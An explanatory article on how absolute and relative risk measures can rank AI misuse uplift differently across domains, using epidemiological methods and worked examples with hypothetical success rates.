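# Absolute and relative scales for judging whether AI risk grows faster in some domains than in others

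## What it means to say that AI risk grows faster in one domain

AI developers and governments test new models for capabilities that could help someone cause serious harm, such as skill at virology or at breaking into computer networks. From the results, people may conclude that AI adds to the danger faster in cybersecurity than in biology, for instance, or that it helps novices more than experts. Whether such a comparison is true depends on how one measures an increase. The difference between two probabilities and the ratio between them are both standard measures, and they can rank the same two domains in opposite orders. Epidemiologists worked on this problem decades before it came up in AI, because they had to compare the effect of a drug or an exposure across groups of patients, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

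In a hypothetical domain A, 1% of people who attempt a harmful task succeed with existing tools, and 2% succeed when they also have a newer AI model. In a hypothetical domain B, the model raises the success rate from 10% to 15%. The rate doubled in A and rose by half in B, but A gained one success per hundred attempts while B gained five. Someone could therefore correctly say that the model raised the risk more in A, in relative terms, or more in B, in absolute terms.

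### The measures

The baseline risk is the probability of the outcome without the AI system under study, which is 1% in A and 10% in B. Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes what people can do, compared with existing tools. There are several ways to measure uplift.

The risk difference is the risk with AI minus the baseline risk, measured in percentage points. The risk ratio is the risk with AI divided by the baseline risk. Statisticians call the difference an absolute or additive measure and the ratio a relative or multiplicative one. A rise from 10% to 15% is an increase of 5 percentage points but also of 50 percent, so a headline that calls it "a 5% increase" could be read as a rise from 10% to 10.5%. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (Igelström, Craig and colleagues, 2022), a glossary for epidemiologists, gives an example of each measure, with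 a risk of stroke that rises "by 5 percentage points" and one that rises "by a factor of 1.5", and the increase in domain B fits both descriptions.

| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | 1% | 10% |
| Risk with the newer model | 2% | 15% |
| Risk difference | 1 point | 5 points |
| Risk ratio | 2 | 1.5 |
| Odds ratio | 2.02 | 1.59 |
| Change in log odds | 0.70 | 0.46 |

A risk ratio doesn't show how large the risks are. George, Stead and Ganti (2020), in *What's the Risk*, point out that a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% and a rise from 45% to 90% both have a risk ratio of 2, although the first adds 0.1 percentage points and the second adds 45. The difference between two risks doesn't show how large they are either, since an increase of one percentage point may double a small risk or barely change a large one.

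The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1 − p). In domain A the odds rise from 0.01/0.99, or 0.0101, to 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204, which is an odds ratio of 2.02. This is close to the risk ratio because when an event is rare, 1 − p is close to 1 and the odds are close to the probability. *Key Measures in Epidemiology*, a statistical note, gives about 10% as the highest risk at which this approximation works. Domain B is at that limit, and its odds ratio of 1.59 is already above its risk ratio of 1.5.

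The gap between the odds ratio and the risk ratio becomes large when outcomes are more common. A rise from 45% to 90% has an odds ratio of 11, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% has an odds ratio of about 2.00. An analyst who compared these rises by odds ratios would report a large disparity, even though both have a risk ratio of 2. *Distributional interaction* warns epidemiologists about this error. George and colleagues cite a review of obstetrics and gynaecology research in which 26% of 151 studies misread odds ratios as risk ratios.

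Odds are useful because of their logarithm, the log odds, which is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). It runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so a straight line on that scale never gives a probability below 0% or above 100%. Logistic regression, the usual statistical model for outcomes that either happen or don't, is linear on this scale. Adding a fixed amount to the log odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. The log odds rise from −4.60 to −3.89 in domain A and from −2.20 to −1.73 in domain B, so they rise more in A.

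### Compared with what?

All these measures need a baseline, and the AI literature has more than one. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) takes attackers who make "negligible or no use of AI" as its baseline. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, compare against what a determined user could already do with search engines, public documents and ordinary software. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, define marginal risk as the risk an AI system adds beyond that from existing models or other technologies, so their baseline includes existing AI.

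The choice of baseline changes the measured increase in risk. Suppose that the 1% in domain A already includes help from an older model, and that only 0.5% of people would succeed with no AI at all. If 2% succeed with the newer model, the risk is twice what it was with the older model and four times what it would be without AI. The absolute increase varies less, from 1 percentage point to 1.5. Ratios are sensitive to small changes in the baseline when the baseline is small, and baselines for the worst harms are usually very small.

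"Uplift" also has more than one meaning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how leading organisations define it. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, use it to mean any gain in human performance from access to AI, while the UK's AI safety institute uses it to mean help to bad actors with harmful tasks. In the document that the guidelines examine, OpenAI uses it to mean changes in performance from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no humans.

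### What the evaluations measure

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system has knowledge or skills that could do serious harm, such as the ability to aid a cyberattack. The percentages these evaluations produce measure quite different things.

A benchmark score is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model gets right. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes two biology benchmarks. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on research skills, and a virology test has 322 questions about laboratory know-how, written by specialists. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, so they are the natural source for trend lines. But they don't test people using the model, so a rise from 40% to 60% shows only that the model answers more of the questions correctly, which may not match what happens in use. Bengio and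 colleagues describe an experiment in which language models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

Developers also hire experts to act as adversaries and probe a model for dangerous help, a practice called red-teaming. It can reveal things that no fixed test would. But according to Vaccaro and colleagues, the reports rarely include a comparison with what people could do using conventional tools, and without that baseline, readers can't compute a difference or a ratio.

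The baseline comes from a human uplift trial, in which experimenters randomly assign some people to work with an AI system and others to work with existing tools only, then compare how many in each group succeed. This gives a pair of probabilities like those for domains A and B, from which every measure in the table can be calculated. The trial cannot measure the probability of harm in the world, because its participants are volunteers working on a safe stand-in for the real task, and most people who could do a dangerous thing never try.

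A real-world risk estimate gives the probability of a harmful event over some period, or the expected harm from it. To produce one, an analyst has to judge how many people would make an attempt, how often they would succeed outside a laboratory, and how much harm a success would cause. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes a procedure in which analysts set a baseline, ask experts how a given benchmark score would change each factor, and combine the answers by simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this procedure to nine kinds of cyberattack, with separate estimates for the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success, and the damage. A single benchmark gain can therefore change the estimated risk through several factors at once.

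A gain in a trial can correspond to a smaller change in forecast real-world risk, on both the absolute and the relative scale. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed virologists, biosecurity experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting about a trial of laboratory work by novices, which had found no significant benefit from language models. They asked the panel to suppose that a repeat with newer models found a success rate of 25% with the models and 5% with the internet alone, a gain of 20 percentage points or a risk ratio of 5. Under that assumption, the panel's median forecast of the probability of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, an increase of 0.4 percentage points or a ratio of about 2.3.

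The difference shrank, as expected, because most novices who gain a skill will never use it to attack anyone. The ratio shrank too, presumably because outbreaks can also come from laboratory accidents and from experts, and helping novices does little to change those risks.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, uses an explicit model to make a similar conversion. If AI gave a key laboratory capability to another 10% of people with science and engineering bachelor's degrees, and also helped with planning, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. A ten-point gain in a trial would thus add less than one percentage point to the yearly risk, but multiply that risk by nearly 7. The uncertainty is larger than this effect, since Righetti's 90% ranges run from 0.02% to 1.4% for the baseline and from 0.15%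 to 13% with AI, each spanning a factor of seventy or more.

Some researchers doubt that the evidence can support this kind of conversion. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the link from test results to real-world harm as an unsolved problem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) builds quantitative models but concludes that the evidence on biological risk is too thin to support a numerical threshold.

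### Two questions inside one phrase

A context is a domain, user group, language or setting where the effect of AI is measured separately. "The risk grows across contexts" can mean that access to AI has a larger effect in one context than in another, or that the effect increases faster in one context than in another from one model generation to the next.

The question about size needs only one model. If the answer is yes, epidemiologists call it effect-measure modification, meaning that the chosen measure of effect varies from one context to another. The definition specifies a measure because, as Igelström and colleagues note, whether modification exists at all can depend on the scale. *A counterfactual approach to bias and effect modification* therefore repeats advice to name the measure each time, writing "risk-difference modification" instead of the unqualified term. Bulbulia (2024), in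 *Methods in causal inference. Part 2*, distinguishes effect modification from interaction, which concerns the joint effect of two interventions. Asking whether a model helps experts more than novices is a question about effect modification, since nobody assigns people their expertise. Giving people a model, a training course or both, and comparing the results, would be a study of interaction.

The borrowed concept fits some AI comparisons better than others. Epidemiologists normally compare the risk of the same outcome in different groups, such as stroke in men and in women. Comparing novices with experts on one task follows this pattern, but comparing cybersecurity with biology changes the harmful event as well, so a percentage point of risk means something different in each domain. The differences and ratios can still be calculated, but they don't measure which event is worse.

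Judging whether risk is growing requires results from at least two model generations, and the figures for A and B cover only one. Imagine a domain C with a baseline success rate of 20%, where an older model and its successor each raise the rate to 30%, and a domain D with a baseline of 2%, where the older model raises it to 3% and the successor to 5%. The effect in percentage points is larger in C for both models (10 and 10, against 1 and 3), but it grows only in D. A report that AI is "more of a problem" in C would therefore be consistent with a report that the problem is "growing faster" in D. If both effects were growing, the comparison of their growth would also depend on the scale, because an increase from 1 point to 3 can be described as a gain of 2 points or as a tripling.

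Direct evidence on growth is hard to collect because large human trials can take months, and new models arrive in the meantime. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports interviews with 16 people who had run such trials, whose difficulties included quickly changing models and shifts in how well users perform without AI. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using a regression to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, with human trials only for spot checks. Their equation defines uplift as the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it, so anyone who uses it measures uplift on a relative scale.

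### Decisions that need a scale

A description of risk growth can include both the absolute and the relative figures, but a decision often has to be based on one of them. Three uses in AI governance require this choice.

Risk thresholds are stated limits on how much risk, or how much added risk, is acceptable. A limit of 3 percentage points of added risk would block the newer model in domain B but allow it in domain A. A rule against doubling any risk would do the reverse. Total risk in B would have exceeded a 5% cap even before the newer model arrived.

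Harm totals combine several dangers into one figure. The usual figure is expected harm, which is the number of attempts times the probability of success times the harm per success, summed over the pathways to harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* bases its limits for misuse on this quantity and separates the harm that would occur anyway from the harm that AI adds. The success rates for A and B are not enough to determine which domain contributes more harm. If ten times as many people attempt the task in A as in B, the newer model causes twice as many extra successes in A. The harm per success may differ by far more than that.

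Policy triggers are rules that require an action, such as tighter security or a restricted release, when an evaluation produces a specified result. Zhang describes AI companies' safety policies as nested if-then commitments of this kind, and nearly all the published policies include triggers for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Researchers who suggest numbers use different units. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold uplift as an example of the smallest effect a safety study should be able to detect, while Righetti states the laboratory part of a capability threshold as an extra 10% of a group succeeding. If a company turned each figure into a trigger, a rise in the success rate from 1% to 6% would set off only the first, while a rise from 40% to 55% would set off only the second.

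## Why the answer changes with the scale

The figures for domains A and B fit into a two-by-two table. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) labels each cell of such a table with two digits, one for each factor. A digit is 1 if its factor is present and 0 if it is absent. Here the first digit stands for access to the newer model and the second for being in domain B.

| | Without the newer model | With the newer model |
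|---|---|---|
| Domain A | p00 = 1% | p10 = 2% |
| Domain B | p01 = 10% | p11 = 15% |

Strictly speaking, the table shows effect-measure modification, but the arithmetic is the same as for interaction, and most of the literature uses that word.

### Two predictions for one cell

Suppose an analyst knows the first three risks and predicts p11 by assuming that the model has the same effect in both domains. If "the same effect" means the same number of percentage points, the model adds 1 point in B, as it did in A, and the prediction is 11%. If it means the same ratio, the model doubles the risk in B, and the prediction is 20%.

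In symbols, the additive prediction is p10 + p01 − p00 and the multiplicative prediction is p10 × p01 / p00. Subtracting one from the other gives the gap between them:

(p10 × p01 / p00) − (p10 + p01 − p00) = (p10 − p00)(p01 − p00) / p00

For A and B the gap is 1 × 9 / 1, or 9 percentage points. It is zero only if one of the brackets is zero, meaning that either the model makes no difference in A or the two domains have the same baseline risk. If both factors matter, the actual risk can match at most one of the predictions, so there must be interaction on at least one scale. VanderWeele and Knol consider it fairly uninteresting to report that an interaction exists on some scale, since that only means both factors affect the outcome.

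The two scales rank the domains in opposite orders because the actual risk in B, 15%, is above the additive prediction of 11% and below the multiplicative prediction of 20%. Any value between those predictions would have the same result. The scales agree only outside that range. If the risk in B had risen to 10.5%, the effect would have been smaller in B on both scales, and if it had risen to 25%, the effect would have been larger in B on both.

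The range is wide here because the baselines are far apart. If the baseline in B were 1.5%, the predictions would be 2.5% and 3%, and few results could fall between them.

Observed risks can also fall between the additive and multiplicative predictions. VanderWeele and Knol give the risk of lung cancer as 0.11% for people who neither smoked nor were exposed to asbestos, 0.67% for those exposed only to asbestos, 0.95% for those who only smoked, and 4.50% for those with both exposures. The additive prediction for the last group is 1.51% and the multiplicative prediction is 5.79%. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of Interaction*, describe another study of the same exposures, in which people with both had 43.1 times the risk of people with neither. The additive prediction was 30.9 times and the multiplicative prediction was 221.3 times.

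The observed risk was about 70% of the way from the additive to the multiplicative prediction in one data set and about 6% in the other. Some of that difference could be chance, because the 95% confidence interval around 43.1 ran from 20.1 to 88.6. That interval excludes the multiplicative prediction but not the additive one.

### Measuring the departure

The interaction contrast, p11 − p10 − p01 + p00, is the actual risk minus the additive prediction. For A and B it is 15 − 2 − 10 + 1, or 4 percentage points, which is also the difference between the two risk differences, 5 and 1. The multiplicative measure is the actual risk divided by the multiplicative prediction, 15/20, or 0.75, which is also the ratio of the two risk ratios, 1.5 and 2. A contrast of 0 would mean no interaction on the additive scale, and a ratio of 1 would mean none on the multiplicative scale.

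Many studies report only ratios, which aren't enough to compute the contrast. Epidemiologists then use the relative excess risk due to interaction (RERI), which is the contrast divided by p00. It equals RR11 − RR10 − RR01 + 1, where each RR is the risk in that cell divided by the risk in the first cell. For A and B the RERI is 15 − 2 − 10 + 1 = 4, so the excess is four times the baseline risk in A. The contrast is 4 percentage points, and the two numbers match only because p00 is 1%.

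If all four risks were a tenth as large, the contrast would fall to 0.4 points but the RERI would still be 4. VanderWeele and Knol therefore use the RERI to determine the direction of an additive interaction and warn against comparing its size between populations with different baselines. Multiplying the RERI by the baseline risk gives the absolute amount, as Basten, van Tuijl and colleagues (2024) note in *Estimating additive interaction in 2-stage individual participant data meta-analysis*. If an AI developer published only multiples of an undisclosed baseline, readers could work out the sign of the additive interaction but not how many extra successes it represented.

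Basten and colleagues add that the RERI is valid only for factors that raise the risk. Ratios for harmful factors can take any value above 1, while those for protective factors must fall between 0 and 1, and mixing the two can give inconsistent results. An analyst studying a safeguard can avoid this by reversing the coding, so that the safeguard's absence is the risk factor.

### Disagreements that a new scale can remove

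Psychologists met the same problem in memory experiments. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined testing recall after 5 seconds and after 20 seconds under two conditions. The probability of a correct answer fell further in one condition. This doesn't establish that people forget faster in that condition, because the researcher is interested in the quality of the stored memory, and nobody knows exactly how that quality translates into a probability of recall. Loftus drew four possible relationships, and in all of them better memories gave better recall. Forgetting was still faster in the same condition under two of them, equally fast in both conditions under another, and faster in the other condition under the last.

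Berrington de González and Cox call an interaction removable if some transformation of the outcome scale makes the effects additive. The interaction between the model and the domain is removable. The effect is larger in B in percentage points (5 against 1) and larger in A in logarithms (0.69 against 0.41), so a scale between the two should make them equal. The fourth root comes very close. The fourth roots of 1, 2, 10 and 15 are 1.00, 1.19, 1.78 and 1.97, an increase of 0.19 in both domains. But it would be hard to explain what the fourth root of a probability means. Berrington de González and Cox warn against this kind of simplification, with the example of a cube root, which might make sense for a volume but rarely for anything else.

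All these transformations are monotonic, so they can stretch one part of the scale and compress another but cannot turn an increase into a decrease. Suppose the newer model raised the success rate of attacks from 1% to 2% in one domain and lowered it from 10% to 8% in another, perhaps because it helped defenders more there. The effects would have opposite signs on every such scale, so no change of scale would remove this difference, which is called a crossover interaction. Berrington de González and Cox give a medical example from a large British study of women, in which one type of hormone therapy was associated with 1.54 times the risk of endometrial cancer in women of normal weight and 0.67 times the risk in obese women.

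Lines on a graph may also cross in only one of the two ways of plotting the data, so Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, check both. Suppose the model raised the risk from 1% to 12% in domain A and from 10% to 11% in domain B. If each line represents a domain, the lines cross because A overtook B. If one line shows the risks without the model and the other shows the risks with it, they don't cross because the model raised both risks. The increase in A is larger on every monotonic scale because the interval from 1% to 12% contains the interval from 10% to 11%. Whenever one interval contains the other, all monotonic scales rank the increases the same way. If neither contains the other, as with 1% to 2% and 10% to 15%, some monotonic scales show a larger increase in the first domain and others show a larger increase in the second.

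If AI has exactly zero effect in one domain, the effect stays zero on any scale, so in theory changing the scale can't remove the interaction. In practice, however, a non-significant result does not show that an effect is zero. Wagenmakers and colleagues are especially wary of conditions that are too easy or too hard, where small differences are difficult to detect. If a task is so hard that nobody completes it with or without AI, measured uplift will be zero even if the model has made people considerably more capable.

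Comparisons with more domains and more models can rule out an additive scale even if no lines cross. An example from Loftus, recast here in terms of AI, has these success rates:

| | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest model | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Middle model | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Newest model | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Suppose that on some scale each result were the sum of a contribution from the model and one from the domain. The newest model does better in domain 2 than the middle model does in domain 3 (70% against 65%), and the middle model does better in domain 1 than the oldest model does in domain 2 (45% against 35%). If we add these two inequalities, the contributions of the middle model and domain 2 cancel, so the newest model must do better in domain 1 than the oldest model does in domain 3. But it does worse (50% against 55%), so no such scale exists.

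Researchers often overlook whether transforming the scale could remove an interaction. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 66 significant interactions from the 2008 volume of *Psychology and Aging*. Only four were clearly non-removable, while 20 were removable and 42 were borderline. When they gave a questionnaire to 100 people, mostly psychology students and faculty, only four recognised a removable interaction as such.

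A removable interaction can still be real. Berrington de González and Cox point out that accepting only reversals as evidence would mean missing important differences in size. How much a removable interaction matters depends on why one is measuring the probability. Loftus assumed that a probability of recall is interesting only as evidence about memory. Benchmark scores are often used similarly, as evidence of an underlying capability. A rise from 40% to 60% on one benchmark and from 80% to 90% on another doesn't establish which capability improved more, because the scores depend on how many easy and hard questions each benchmark contains. But the probability that an attack succeeds matters in itself, regardless of how the attackers' underlying skill changed.

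### Counting successes or failures

Ratios also depend on which outcome one counts. Suppose a safeguard improves from blocking 99% of attacks to blocking 99.9%. The ratio of the two block rates is 99.9/99, or 1.009, which looks like almost no change. But the share of attacks that get through fell from 1% to 0.1%, a tenfold reduction. The risk difference is 0.9 percentage points for either outcome, apart from its sign. The odds ratio is 10.1 for blocked attacks and 1/10.1 for attacks that get through, so it also shows a change of the same size for both.

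In *Mindel C. Sheps*, Huitfeldt (2022) credits Sheps, a biostatistician, with first describing a solution to this problem, in a 1958 medical article about whether to count the living or the dead. Besides the standard risk ratio, one can calculate a survival ratio, which is the probability of *not* having the outcome with the treatment divided by the same probability without it. For A and B, "survival" means that the attempt fails. The failure rate drops from 99% to 98% in A, a ratio of 0.990, and from 90% to 85% in B, a ratio of 0.944. The relative change is therefore larger in A if one counts successes and larger in B if one counts failures, so a claim that risk grew more "in relative terms" needs to specify which outcome is counted.

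Shannin and Brumback (2021), in *Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification*, calculated that if one draws all four risks at random between 0 and 1, the two ratios disagree one time in six about which group has the larger effect. They also proved that when the two ratios agree, the risk difference and the odds ratio agree with them. An analyst can therefore check whether all four measures agree by calculating only the two ratios.

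The one-in-six figure may be a poor guide to dangerous capabilities, because the risks of harmful outcomes are usually small rather than spread evenly between 0 and 1. When risks are small, the survival ratio is close to 1 minus the risk difference, so the two measures rank contexts in nearly the same order. The survival ratio and the risk ratio will then disagree in roughly the same cases as the risk difference and the risk ratio.

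Shannin and Brumback recommend reporting both ratios, along with the risks themselves where possible. They cite a review of 222 papers in which 68% did not give the risks in the abstract and 35% did not give them anywhere.

The choice of ratio also matters when someone uses a result from one context to predict the result in another. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives the formula that each measure implies for a new baseline. The table below applies these formulas to the effect in domain A, where the risk rose from 1% to 2%.

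| Measure assumed constant | Value in domain A | Predicted risk from a 10% baseline | Predicted risk from a 60% baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | 1 point | 11.0% | 61.0% |
| Survival ratio | 0.990 | 10.9% | 60.4% |
| Odds ratio | 2.02 | 18.3% | 75.2% |
| Risk ratio | 2 | 20.0% | 120% (impossible) |

None of the measures gives the 15% observed in B, so none is constant across these two domains. A risk ratio of 2 is impossible at a baseline of 60%, because it would give a probability of 120%.

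Under two strong assumptions that Huitfeldt and colleagues state, one minus the survival ratio is the share of people who respond to the treatment. The first is that the treatment never prevents the outcome in anyone who would otherwise have had it. The second is that whether a person responds to the treatment is independent of the causes of the baseline risk. For AI, the assumptions would mean that the model never makes a capable person fail, and that it is as likely to be able to help people who would succeed anyway as people who would not. The share of people the model is able to help would then be 1.0% in A and 5.6% in B.

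### Product terms in regression

Researchers usually test for interaction with a regression that includes a variable for each factor and the product of those variables. If the variables are coded 0 and 1, the product is 1 only in the last cell of the table, where both variables are 1. The product's coefficient measures how far that cell departs from the sum of the separate effects, on whatever scale the regression uses.

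| Regression | Scale on which effects add up | Product coefficient for A and B | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Probability | +0.04 | Interaction contrast of 4 points |
| Log-linear | Log of the probability | −0.29 | Ratio of risk ratios, 0.75 |
| Logistic | Log odds | −0.24 | Ratio of odds ratios, 0.79 |

All three regressions fit the four risks perfectly, but the coefficient is positive in one and negative in the others. Logistic and log-linear regressions can also disagree. If the last risk were 19%, the logistic coefficient would be positive and the log-linear coefficient negative.

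A logistic coefficient of zero means that the odds ratios are equal. For A and B, this would require a risk of 18.3% in the last cell, so the model would add 8.3 percentage points in B and only 1 point in A. A coefficient of zero therefore doesn't mean that the model adds equal risk in both domains. A real study would more likely report that the coefficient was not significantly different from zero, which is even weaker evidence of equal added risk because the study may have been too small to detect a difference.

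In *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, Rohrer and Arslan simulated data on 10,000 employees of a company that tests whether mentoring stops people from quitting. Mentoring cut the quitting rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among those on site. Mentoring worked less well on site according to both the interaction coefficient in a logistic regression and the risk ratios, which were 0.24 for remote workers and 0.70 on site. But in percentage points it worked better on site, where the quitting rate fell by 13.9 points, compared with 3.4 for remote workers.

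Researchers in different fields interpret such results differently. According to Rohrer and Arslan, psychologists tend to interpret the logistic coefficient directly, while an editorial comment in a leading sociology journal told authors not to draw conclusions about interaction from it. Rohrer and Arslan argue that the question should determine the scale, and that a field's convention is not a good enough reason to choose one.

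Logistic regression is popular partly because it guarantees valid probabilities. Without that guarantee, software for linear and log-linear regressions often fails to find a solution when researchers add other variables, such as age. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 epidemiological studies, of which 61% assessed interaction or effect modification but only one reported an additive measure.

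One can still recover the additive interaction from a logistic regression. Call the coefficients for the two factors g1 and g2 and the product coefficient g3. Replacing the risk ratios in the RERI with odds ratios gives:

RERI ≈ exp(g1 + g2 + g3) − exp(g1) − exp(g2) + 1

The RERI formula works well with odds ratios only if the outcome is rare in all four cells. For A and B, the odds ratios relative to the first cell are 2.02, 11.0 and 17.5, and the formula gives 5.45 when the true RERI is 4. Kalilani and Atashili (2006), in *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios*, simulated 100,000 combinations of risks to see how large the error could get. The formula always gave the right sign when there was an additive interaction, but it could also indicate an interaction when there was none. For example, if the baseline risk is 30%, either factor alone raises it to 60% and both together raise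 it to 90%, the effects are exactly additive and the true RERI is 0, but the formula gives 15.

For common outcomes, it is better to convert the regression back into probabilities first. *Estimation of causal effect measures with the R-package stdReg* (Sjölander, 2018) describes how to do this. The analyst fits the logistic regression and uses it to predict every participant's probability of the outcome under each of the four combinations of factors. Averaging the predictions over all participants gives four risks, which the analyst can use to calculate the interaction contrast or the RERI without assuming that the outcome is rare. If the regression has no variables besides the two factors and their product, the four averages equal the observed risks.

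Basten and colleagues pool the coefficients across studies first, then calculate a single RERI. They advise against calculating a RERI in each study and averaging the results, because the average may not match the pooled effects of the two factors and their product.

A confidence interval for the result has to account for uncertainty in all the estimates together. The delta method does this by treating the formula as approximately a straight line near the estimates and combining their variances and covariances. The analyst can instead use bootstrapping, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data.

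These intervals can be wide even in large studies. With 500 people in each of the four cells and the success rates given for A and B, the interaction contrast would be 4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −0.4 to 8.4. The multiplicative measure would be 0.75, with an interval from about 0.25 to 2.3. Neither result would establish that the model's effect differs between the domains. At the same success rates, the interval for the contrast would begin to exclude zero at about 600 people per cell, but the interval for the multiplicative measure would not exclude 1 until about 7,500. The multiplicative measure is much less precise because it depends heavily on the rarest outcome, and in domain A only five of the 500 people without the newer model would succeed.

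## Which scale epidemiologists recommend, and why some disagree

Most epidemiologists who write about methods recommend examining an interaction on both scales and using the additive one for public health decisions. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, give clinicians that advice. Epidemiologists agree less about how causes combine in the body, or about which measure will still hold in a new population. Thompson and Zhao (2023), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*, report a consensus that biological interaction means a departure from additivity. But Whitcomb and Naimi (2023), in *Interaction in Theory and in Practice*, call this "an open point of debate" and add that the data can't settle it, because how well a model fits the data doesn't show which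 scale is right.

The dispute goes back to the 1970s. In 1980 Rothman, Greenland and Walker tried to clear it up by separating several questions that had all been called "interaction". These were whether a regression needs a product term, whether two causes act together in the body, how many cases a public programme would prevent, and what an individual should do. Much of the later argument is about which of these questions a given scale can be used to answer.

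### Smoking and asbestos on both scales

The standard example is lung cancer among people who smoke, work with asbestos, or both. The table gives risks per 100,000 people from two data sets. One column uses Thompson and Zhao's close approximation of data from Hammond and colleagues, who compared deaths among 17,800 asbestos workers and 73,763 other workers. The other uses figures from Hilt and colleagues, which appeared above as percentages.

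| | Hammond data | Hilt data |
|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 11.3 | 110 |
| Asbestos only | 54.6 | 670 |
| Smoking only | 121.1 | 950 |
| Both exposures | 601.9 | 4,500 |
| Additive prediction for both | 164 | 1,510 |
| Multiplicative prediction for both | 585 | 5,790 |

In the Hammond data, asbestos multiplied the risk of death by 4.8 among non-smokers and by 5.0 among smokers. Thompson and Zhao found no sign of a departure from multiplicativity (P = 0.96). But asbestos added 43 deaths per 100,000 non-smokers and 481 per 100,000 smokers. The joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects by 438 deaths per 100,000 (95% interval 214 to 661). A researcher who ran only a logistic regression would have reported no interaction, although many epidemiology textbooks use these data to illustrate one.

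In the Hilt data, asbestos multiplied the risk by 6.1 among non-smokers but by 4.7 among smokers. It added 560 cases per 100,000 non-smokers and 3,550 per 100,000 smokers. The two studies therefore differ on whether the effects multiply, but in both, the joint effect is far above the sum of the separate effects.

### A hundred treatments

The public-health argument for the additive scale is that it shows where a limited resource will help the most people. *A Tutorial on Interaction* traces this argument to Blot and Day (1979), Saracci (1980), and Rothman, Greenland and Walker (1980), and illustrates it with a drug in short supply. The drug raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% among patients with one genotype and from 4% to 9% among patients with another. The risk ratio is larger in the first group (2.5 against 2.25), but 100 doses cure three extra people there and five in the second group.

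The number of extra cures is the number of doses times the risk difference. It also equals doses × baseline × (risk ratio − 1), which gives 100 × 0.02 × 1.5 = 3 and 100 × 0.04 × 1.25 = 5. The ratio alone doesn't determine the answer because the baselines differ. The same arithmetic applies to preventing disease. If a programme could remove asbestos from the homes of only some people in the Hilt data, it would prevent more cancers by starting with the smokers, although the risk ratio is higher for non-smokers.

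Equal ratios can also mislead. Women who carry a gene variant called factor V Leiden have roughly seven times the usual risk of a dangerous blood clot, and oral contraceptives multiply the risk by about the same factor in carriers as in non-carriers. The pill therefore causes roughly seven times as many extra clots per thousand carriers as per thousand non-carriers. VanderWeele and Knol warn that a doctor who sees only the equal ratios might conclude that carrier status doesn't matter when prescribing the pill.

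In some data, both scales give the same ranking. Kowall and colleagues describe a Dutch study of deaths after a heart attack, in which diabetes raised mortality by 25.2 percentage points among depressed patients and by 9.8 points among the rest. The risk ratios were 2.16 and 1.73, so diabetes had a larger effect among depressed patients on both scales.

The allocation argument also depends on doses being scarce. If a hospital had enough for everyone and the drug helped both groups, it would treat both and would not need to know which benefits more. That decision would change only if there were a crossover interaction, in which the drug harms one group.

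### Causes that act together

Another argument for the additive scale comes from a model of causation that Rothman published in 1976. In this model, a sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together make the disease inevitable, and each condition is a component cause. For example, phenylketonuria, a metabolic disease, occurs only when a person has a genetic defect and eats a diet that contains the amino acid phenylalanine.

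Rothman and Greenland (2005) argue in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* that the strength of a cause depends on the prevalence of the other causes it acts with. In phenylketonuria, for example, the gene seems to explain the whole disease where everyone eats phenylalanine, but it would have no effect if nobody did. The size of an effect therefore depends partly on the population, whichever scale one uses.

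If nobody needs both smoking and asbestos to fall ill, and nobody who would fall ill from one alone would also fall ill from the other alone, then the two exposures cause separate groups of cases and their effects add up. An excess over the sum means some people needed both. In the Hammond data, 602 of every 100,000 people with both exposures died of lung cancer. On the simplest reading, 11 would have died anyway, 43 died because of asbestos alone and 110 because of smoking alone, which leaves 438 who would have lived if either exposure had been absent. Removing smoking would prevent 91% of the 602 deaths, and removing asbestos would prevent 80%. Those shares add up to 171% because the 438 deaths count towards both.

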